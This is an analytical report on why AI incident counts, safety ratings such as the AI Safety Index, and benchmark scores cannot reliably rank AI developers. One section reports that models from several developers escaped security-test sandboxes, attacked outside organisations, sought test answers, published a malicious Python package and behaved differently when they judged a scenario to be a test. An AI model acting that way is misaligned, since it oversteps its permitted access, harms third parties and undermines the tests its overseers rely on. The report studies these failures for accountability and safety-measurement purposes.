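Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to include. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database had received. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some also use keyword alerts and searches. The reading habits of about a hundred people therefore strongly influence what the database contains.

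The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. It takes its data from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither.

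Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor and 1,460 in the AIID. Part of the gap comes from duplicates, because the monitor can treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they were published more than four days apart. It also picks up articles that discuss a type of harm but no particular incident.

The monitor sometimes has duplicate entries, even from the same day. In August 2026, it added two about a Meta model that broke into another company's system during a security test. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered the other company's internal systems. The monitor also classed a brief outage of Anthropic's Claude as an incident, although its entry, the OECD's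 *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), mentions no injuries or other significant harm.

A third well-known record, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that nobody has finished a systematic check of the classifications.

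### How a developer gets its total

The AI Incident Database can list a company as an incident's developer, its deployer (the organisation that put the system to use), both, or a party harmed by it. OpenAI's page includes both failures of deployed systems and complaints about how the company does business. Its entries involve a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up, an actress who objected to a voice that sounded like hers, low-skilled criminals who used ChatGPT to write malicious software, and Kenyan workers who had to read disturbing text while labelling data for OpenAI.

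Several comparisons of companies have used such records, with different results. Surfshark, which sells online privacy software, once counted 48 incidents in the AI Incident Database for Facebook, 40 for Tesla, 39 for OpenAI, 33 for Google and 24 for Amazon. Facebook's 48 were 9% of the total, so the database must have had only about 530 incidents then.

An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covered only incidents involving the ten developers with the most reports. OpenAI was involved in 14% of them and Meta in 10%. The number of incidents involving OpenAI had jumped in 2023, just after it released ChatGPT.

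The most recent comparison seems to be in *Whose Risks Count?*, which merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database into 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the most incidents, followed by OpenAI. Among companies that don't file reports with the US financial regulator, OpenAI had the most, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X.

Google went from fourth in Surfshark's count to first in this one, and OpenAI went from third to second. This could be because their systems became more dangerous relative to Facebook's and Tesla's, because both companies released chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, or because the two counts drew on different databases.

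### Why the totals cannot rank developers

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a failure and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each stage compound. Suppose that 80% of one developer's failures get through each stage and 70% of another's do. About 26% of the first developer's failures (0.8⁶) would reach the database, but only 12% of the second's (0.7⁶). If both developers' systems had the same amount of use and the same failure rate, the first would have more than twice as many entries.

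Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, shocking events in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot or gradual emotional harm rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. None of the records came from a child. A developer whose product makes many users slightly worse off could therefore have fewer recorded incidents than one whose product gave a single outrageous answer.

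The developer was unknown in nearly half the incidents in MIT's older analysis. The problem is worst for deliberate misuse, where *Whose Risks Count?* could not identify any company behind 1,706 of 3,828 incidents. A victim of a faked video usually can't tell which model made it, whereas a screenshot of a chatbot's reply often shows the product's name. Incident totals may therefore be far too low for makers of image and video tools, and of models that anyone can download and run privately.

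Even when the developer is known, someone else may share the blame. A car dealer's chatbot built on ChatGPT agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for $1, and the AIID lists ChatGPT among the deployers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, reportedly threatened its users. For that incident, the database lists Microsoft as developer and deployer and OpenAI as one of the parties harmed. A ranking could change depending on whether it counts an incident against the company that built the model, the company that built a product with it, or both.

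*Whose Risks Count?* normally attributed incidents to the company that provided or deployed the finished system. Also counting the makers of components, such as the model inside the system, added only 53 incidents to a sample of 1,901. But the sample covered only companies that file with the US financial regulator, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting component makers probably matters more for these two, because many other businesses build products on their models.

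The recorded dates of incidents are also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date in the database with the date the harm began, for incidents where it could find both. The database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was at least 485 days later. A frontier developer may have replaced its main model in that time, so an incident recorded this year may be weak evidence about the model it sells now.

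### Dividing by use

Abraham and colleagues found that counts based on press reports barely tracked California's crash reports. They have proposed a model that turns AIID counts into rates by dividing incidents by estimates of use, correcting for late reports, and using Google search data to adjust for changes in public attention.

Mengesha and colleagues used a similar approach to study how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users bring it up. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

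The researchers then estimated the true numbers by applying OpenAI's published figures to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published tests of how often each version of its model responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that matched | 8 | 77 |
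| Separate cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Bad responses rose by about two-thirds while conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell by almost half. Someone who followed only the OECD entries would have thought chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

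These estimates may be too high because OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, and ordinary ones probably went better. The trend is more believable, but Mengesha and colleagues' model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. The estimates also don't show differences between developers, because the researchers assumed that every chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

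Dividing incident counts by use can reverse a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues give user numbers for ChatGPT and for Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, an average of roughly 575 million if growth was steady. This table combines real user numbers with invented incident counts.

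| | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 2025 | 575 million a week | 45 million a month |
| Reported incidents (invented) | 20 | 4 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.03 | 0.09 |

ChatGPT has five times as many incidents as the other service, but well under half as many per user. These rates use weekly users for ChatGPT and monthly users for the other service. ChatGPT must have more monthly users than weekly ones, so using monthly users for both would widen the gap in rates.

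However, hours of use may be a better measure of exposure than number of users. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, and its characters are designed to keep people talking. If its average user spent three times as long in conversation as ChatGPT's, ChatGPT would have slightly more incidents per hour, and the order would change back. Outsiders don't have reliable figures for hours spent on either service, so they can't tell which order is right.

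### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to measure how dangerous its hacking skills are. The models usually ran without the safeguards of the public versions, so these events are not strictly failures of deployed systems. But they show how much a developer's list of incidents depends on who looks for them.

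OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Two of its models had found a previously unknown flaw in their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion. According to WUWM (2026), it did so before the models got the answers, but according to the AIID's entry, the models had reportedly already accessed them.

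Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records that began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

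Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in records that its search had missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

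| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a British test | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |

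Meta confirmed a case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It too came from a mistake in the set-up. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, had also worked on the tests in which Anthropic's models broke out. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* was an exclusive, so a journalist may have made the case public before Meta was ready to. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full account later. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of real companies during tests, and The Indian Express put the number at three.

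The AI Incident Database has one entry from OpenAI's disclosure and three from Anthropic's July post. The attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 have separate entries, and the third is for an unreleased research model. Four runs by Opus 4.7 against the same company are counted as a single incident. Another editor could have counted the July post as one incident or as six.

### Less safe or more watchful

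Anthropic usually gets better safety grades than its competitors, yet it disclosed four of these break-ins, while OpenAI and Meta each disclosed one. This could be because its models are more likely to break in, because it tests them more, or because it searches harder for incidents.

There is good evidence that Anthropic searched hard. Neither the organisations it reached nor Irregular had detected the break-ins, so without the search its list of incidents would probably have been empty. A developer that never checked its old test records could have had just as many incidents and disclosed none.

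The incidents also provide evidence of poor safety. Some went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic started looking only after another company's models had been caught. Its pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers edited the record of the test to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

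Anthropic's interpretation also became less favourable as it learned more. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A company's first account of an incident may therefore be too reassuring.

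Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the counts cannot show how much each contributes. If two developers each had five break-ins, and one detected 80% of its break-ins while the other detected 20%, they would report four and one. Chance alone could also produce this difference. If each of five incidents were equally likely to occur at either of two developers, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that one developer had at least four.

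A fairer comparison would require the same search at every developer. Anthropic has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. If METR ran the same investigation at OpenAI, Google and Meta, differences in what it found would be much better evidence of differences in safety.

Even then, each developer's total would need a sensible denominator, because the failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. But most of those runs may never have given a model a real chance to attack an outsider. When Anthropic later simulated a situation that did, with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

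In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. The rate differed by a factor of more than two and a half between two versions that one developer released within months of each other. But newer versions do not always behave better. Anthropic considered the behaviour of Mythos 5, which was newer than Opus 4.7, the most worrying of the incidents it studied in depth.

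The UK AI Security Institute found a similar difference when it replayed its own incident. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. If the real difference is anywhere near this large, a company-wide reputation cannot accurately describe all of a developer's models.

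A developer can also add to its list of recorded incidents by catching other people's misuse of its products. Anthropic itself identified a Chinese state-linked spying operation that used Claude Code, and the AI Incident Database includes it. Anthropic's page in the database also lists a security firm's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Anyone who counts the entries on that page without reading them would count this attack on the company as a failure of its models.

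### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have sued chatbot companies after relatives who had confided in a chatbot killed themselves. According to Mengesha and colleagues, many of the dead were teenagers, some had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot, and the suits allege that it lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases.

Lawsuits have some advantages over news reports as evidence. A complaint names the company, describes the harm in detail and often quotes the conversations. A court can also make a company hand over internal documents, which a journalist cannot do.

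But a suit requires a family that finds the messages, connects them to the death and is willing to go to court. It also requires a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed and a defendant that can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which considers lawsuits as one of several measures of AI harm, warns that the rate of new suits depends as much on how lawyers respond to AI as on how much harm AI does. One large settlement could lead to many more suits even if the chatbots stayed the same.

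The number of suits against a developer also grows with its number of users. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot tells them, and as more people use it, more of their families will find relevant messages. An allegation does not prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, and a settlement usually leaves that question open.

A developer that monitors its users can create evidence against itself. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had earlier banned the suspect's ChatGPT account. Its automatic system had flagged conversations about gun violence and staff had reviewed them, but the company had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The AIID lists the failure to alert the police as an incident. A company that never checked for violent conversations would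 have had no warning to pass on, but it would not have been safer.

Lawsuits also overlap with the incident databases. Most of the matching entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD monitor were about self-harm or the lawsuits that followed it. Adding a developer's lawsuits to its incidents would therefore count many deaths twice.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists and lawyers. The main laws differ in who must report, but all require reports to go to officials, not the public.

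| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
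| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar events | State authorities |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European law does not require anyone to combine the reports or share them with the public, and that its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's emergency office to publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and omits the companies' names. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developers had them.

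The American laws would also not cover most of the events in the databases. SB 53's criteria for a reportable incident include injury and dangerous deception, but none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. The developers would probably not have had to report the break-ins to California, even though these are among the most serious known failures of frontier models in tests.

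The EU's rules may produce more useful detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers to reconstruct the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. This would help officials decide whether the fault lay with the model, the business using it or the user. Outsiders will benefit only if officials publish what they learn.

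Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to tell investors about their main risks in public filings. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. After another 23, a company revised an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. For example, after a fatal crash, Tesla revised a warning to mention its Full Self-Driving feature. For the remaining incidents, the companies at most warned about the general type of risk.

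These warnings are a poor guide to a company's own record. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mainly because its filings had long mentioned crashes involving driver assistance. The figure for Meta was 41%. When a company added a new type of AI risk to its filings, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most companies added their warnings after ChatGPT's release, when AI was widely discussed.

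None of these laws appears to require developers to report how much their systems are used along with the incidents. Even a complete list of every developer's serious incidents would therefore not be enough to calculate a failure rate. California collects both crash reports and mileage from self-driving car companies, but SB 53 requires AI developers to report only the incidents.

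## Safety ratings of AI developers compared with tests of their models

Outsiders can't calculate failure rates for AI models, so people often compare developers using expert ratings, the closest thing to a published measure of safety reputation. Researchers also test different developers' models on the same tasks, which avoids the differences in use and reporting that distort incident counts. If ratings predict failures, well-rated developers' models should at least do better in these tests.

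### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts tested a model before its release. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

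Seven experts on AI research and governance then graded the companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each expert decided how much each one mattered. Grades are converted to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

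| Company | Overall score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, this would happen one time in 126. Answering helped partly because it is one of the 37 indicators, and because the answers gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four companies. Companies that care more about safety may also be more willing to answer. It is not possible to tell from the grades alone how much each explanation contributed.

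The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem. It relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, cannot verify their claims, and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The index omits some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. The institute also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure from outside.

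Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could reflect a consensus or the strong opinions of one or two reviewers.

A company's rank can also change quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### SaferAI's ratings

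SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check each one.

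Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated the same five companies, among others, and both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. They differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI put one percentage point apart. But the two ratings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it assessed safety frameworks.

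A third rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they gave credit for explicit commitments, while the other ratings also counted things like published safety research. Meta's framework describes in detail how a catastrophe could happen and what the company would monitor. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on vague phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta therefore looks level with Google DeepMind or far behind it, depending on what the raters chose to count.

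Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate companies that break their promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its evaluations, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. SaferAI had a possible conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

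Ratings of companies' written commitments can go out of date when the commitments change. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### What the index could predict

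Most of the index's 37 indicators describe policies, research or disclosure. One is whether a company endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. An endorsement may reflect a company's priorities, but it has no obvious connection with how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. In the 2026 edition, the institute called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for practice.

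The domain closest to failures in use is "current harms", which has nine indicators. Four are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Three cover privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content, and protection against customers removing a model's safeguards. The institute added the last two in 2026, one on military use and the other on major safety incidents and how the company responded.

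The index therefore already reflects some of the failures it might be used to predict. xAI is the clearest example. Its model had middling benchmark scores, but reviewers gave the company an F for current harms, citing its chatbot's mass production of sexual images of real people, including minors. If xAI had received a C in this domain, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, it would have scored about a third of a point higher overall and ranked fifth instead of seventh. Using the 2026 scores to predict incidents from before June 2026 would be partly circular, because some of those incidents helped determine the scores.

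### Do companies with better frameworks do less harm?

A fairer comparison sets the index's grade for safety frameworks, which covers what companies promise, against its grade for current harms, which mostly covers how their systems behave. The table ranks the nine companies on each grade and gives tied companies the average of the places they share.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Rank | Current harms | Rank | Difference in rank |
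|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 1 | B− | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Meta | C− | 4 | D− | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| xAI | D | 5 | F | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Z.ai | D− | 6.5 | C− | 4.5 | 2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 6.5 | C− | 4.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | F | 8.5 | D− | 6.5 | 2 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 31, which gives a rank correlation of

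1 − (6 × 31) ÷ (9 × 80) ≈ 0.74

This correlation is much stronger than most of those from cars and workplaces. But xAI, which has a published framework, got the joint worst grade for harm, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, came joint fourth on harm. Meta also did much worse on harm than on its framework.

The correlation is weak evidence for two reasons. First, every reviewer received the evidence for all six domains and could grade a company in several of them. A reviewer impressed by Anthropic's framework might grade its incidents more leniently, which would create a correlation even if frameworks had no effect on harm. Second, the sample has only nine companies. The 95% range runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

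Nearly all of the correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six. Among those six, the correlation is only 0.06. As with hospitals and car makers, the ratings may identify a leading group without accurately ranking the other companies.

### Tests of harmful compliance, honesty and agents

Tests by outside researchers are a better check because they don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The index's appendix includes results from May 2026 for one recent model from each of the nine companies except Meta.

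Two of the tests come from Stanford University. HELM Safety combines five sets of questions on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and has a maximum score of 1. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 prompts that a model should refuse under government regulations or companies' own policies, and a model's score is the share it refuses.

The other two tests are part of a collection published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. MASK measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Agent Red Teaming measures how easily attackers can make an AI agent leak confidential information or disobey its instructions. Lower scores are better on both tests.

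| Company | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | MASK (lower is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 17.1 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 53.8 | 68.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 38.5 | No score |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 48.3 | 90.1 |
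| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 32.6 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Rank correlation with the safety-frameworks grade | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

A positive correlation in the last row means that companies with higher frameworks grades tended to do better on the test. The comparison uses the frameworks grade because reviewers should have based it on documents alone. The overall index score correlates more strongly with AIR-Bench and MASK, at about 0.6 for each, but the reviewers had these test results when they graded current harms.

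With eight companies, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so only the result for agents is clearly significant. Attackers succeeded least often against models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more often against Google DeepMind's, and by far the most often against those from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Making an agent resist attackers probably takes a large team and a lot of testing, and well-rated companies are more likely to have both.

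Ratings were worse at predicting which models refuse harmful requests. Alibaba Cloud scored best on HELM Safety and Z.ai scored best on AIR-Bench, though neither has published a safety framework. However, a model can do well on AIR-Bench by refusing too many requests. Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that measures how well a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, while every other model scored at least 0.75.

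Google DeepMind ranked third in the index, but its model scored second worst on honesty, while Z.ai's scored second best. Mistral had or shared the worst score on all four tests, which matches its last place in the index.

A single model can also do very well on one test and badly on another. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes virology questions that experts think a model should refuse, scored so that lower is better. Anthropic's and xAI's models scored 42 and 44, while OpenAI's scored 84 and the rest 98 or more. xAI's model also did the least gratuitous harm in text adventure games, but was among the easiest to attack as an agent. Averaged over the whole collection, it came third, ahead of Google DeepMind's. A buyer would be right to avoid xAI because of its F when choosing an agent to handle confidential files, but the case is weaker for other uses.

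Some of the published scores seem to contain errors. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on HELM Safety's discrimination questions. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The zero probably means that the scoring software could not read the model's answers. The model's average of 0.87 excludes this score; including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move the model down to seventh. The model's AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is also lower than all four of the category scores it should summarise, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. If the true figure is about 0.83, the correlation for AIR-Bench rises from 0.32 to 0.44, because with only eight companies a single score can noticeably change the result.

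### Answers about voting

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, to test how accurately chatbots answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers about 63 contested races from ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products.

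McQue (2026) reported the results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About a third of Claude's answers on how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of all the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

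If the researchers asked every product equally often, the overall rate of 13.9% implies that Perplexity and the three Google products were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Even if Perplexity made no mistakes, Google's products would have averaged just under 10%, about the same as ChatGPT. Of the three developers, Google therefore probably did best and Anthropic worst, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. With only three developers, a reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

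Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's interface for software developers. This concern is reasonable, since experts who tested five models for an earlier election wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from such interfaces can differ from those of the public chatbots. But the nonprofit told McQue that it had found comparable results with Claude's web version. The result also matters to any business that builds a product on Claude through the developer interface, even if the public chatbot behaves differently.

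Another test had similar results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives accuracy scores that appear to come from the same test: 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Claude again did much worse than ChatGPT and Gemini, though this time ChatGPT did better than Gemini. Grok scored lowest, which matches its developer's low rating.

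Wrong voting dates can do real harm, even if they are classed as a problem of accuracy and not of safety. A citizen may lose the chance to vote, and a hospital would worry about the same kind of mistake in a drug dose. But it may be unfair to expect the index to predict such errors, because it is mainly about how companies handle severe risks, and a developer that is careful about biological weapons can still be careless about everyday facts such as registration deadlines.

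Even two tests of accuracy can rank models differently. Anthropic's model had the best truthfulness score of the eight, 0.52, on TrustLLM, another benchmark in the index's appendix. A buyer who relied on that score would have picked the chatbot that made the most mistakes in the test about voting. The two tests used different questions, though, and the researchers may have tested different versions of Claude.

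### One developer, many models

The benchmarks in the index cover one model per company, so they cannot show how much models from the same developer differ. Other evidence suggests the differences can be large. In Anthropic's simulation of a security test, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differed more in harmful behaviour than Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models did on Agent Red Teaming.

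The index also combines evidence about different versions of the same developer's models. For xAI, reviewers saw safety evaluations of Grok 4.1 and benchmark scores for Grok 4.3. By the time the institute published the grades in July, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Sol, but the benchmarks covered neither model.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. Microsoft has long built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. If it still did in October 2026, Copilot made errors in one in four answers and ChatGPT in one in ten mostly because the companies built their products differently, for example in how they searched the web. OpenAI's reputation would then be a poor predictor of how often Copilot misleads voters.

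### Whether test scores match failures in use

Nobody seems to have shown that models with better scores on these tests fail less often in use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. The Future of Life Institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum, not a full picture of harm. One of its reviewers called passing the benchmarks "basic functionality".

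Recorded incidents don't settle the question, because they depend heavily on how many people use a model and how hard its developer looks for problems. The four developers that disclosed break-ins during tests in 2026 were the four highest-rated in the index.

Tests are also likely to differ from real use. Most benchmark questions are short and come from researchers trying to provoke a bad answer, unlike the long conversations behind some of the lawsuits. A model may behave better when it recognises a test.

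Agent Red Teaming may be the most promising benchmark for predicting failures, because its attacks resemble what criminals would try against a company's AI agents. But to predict how often a model fails, its score would have to be multiplied by how often criminals attack it, and they may prefer to attack the most widely used agents rather than the weakest ones.

A proper study would compare each model's pre-release test scores with its later failures per million uses. It should compare models rather than developers, since there are many more models. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.4 would still take nearly 50 models, and more if models from the same developer tend to fail in similar ways.

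## How much weight to give a developer's reputation

An outsider comparing AI developers usually knows little beyond their reputations and a few reported failures. Statisticians combine such evidence by starting with a prior, which is an estimate of the failure rate made before looking at the developer's own record, and adjusting it as the record grows. A buyer, regulator or journalist can do the same with simple arithmetic, using reputation to help set the prior.

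### The formula

estimated failure rate = (a + incidents) ÷ (b + exposure)

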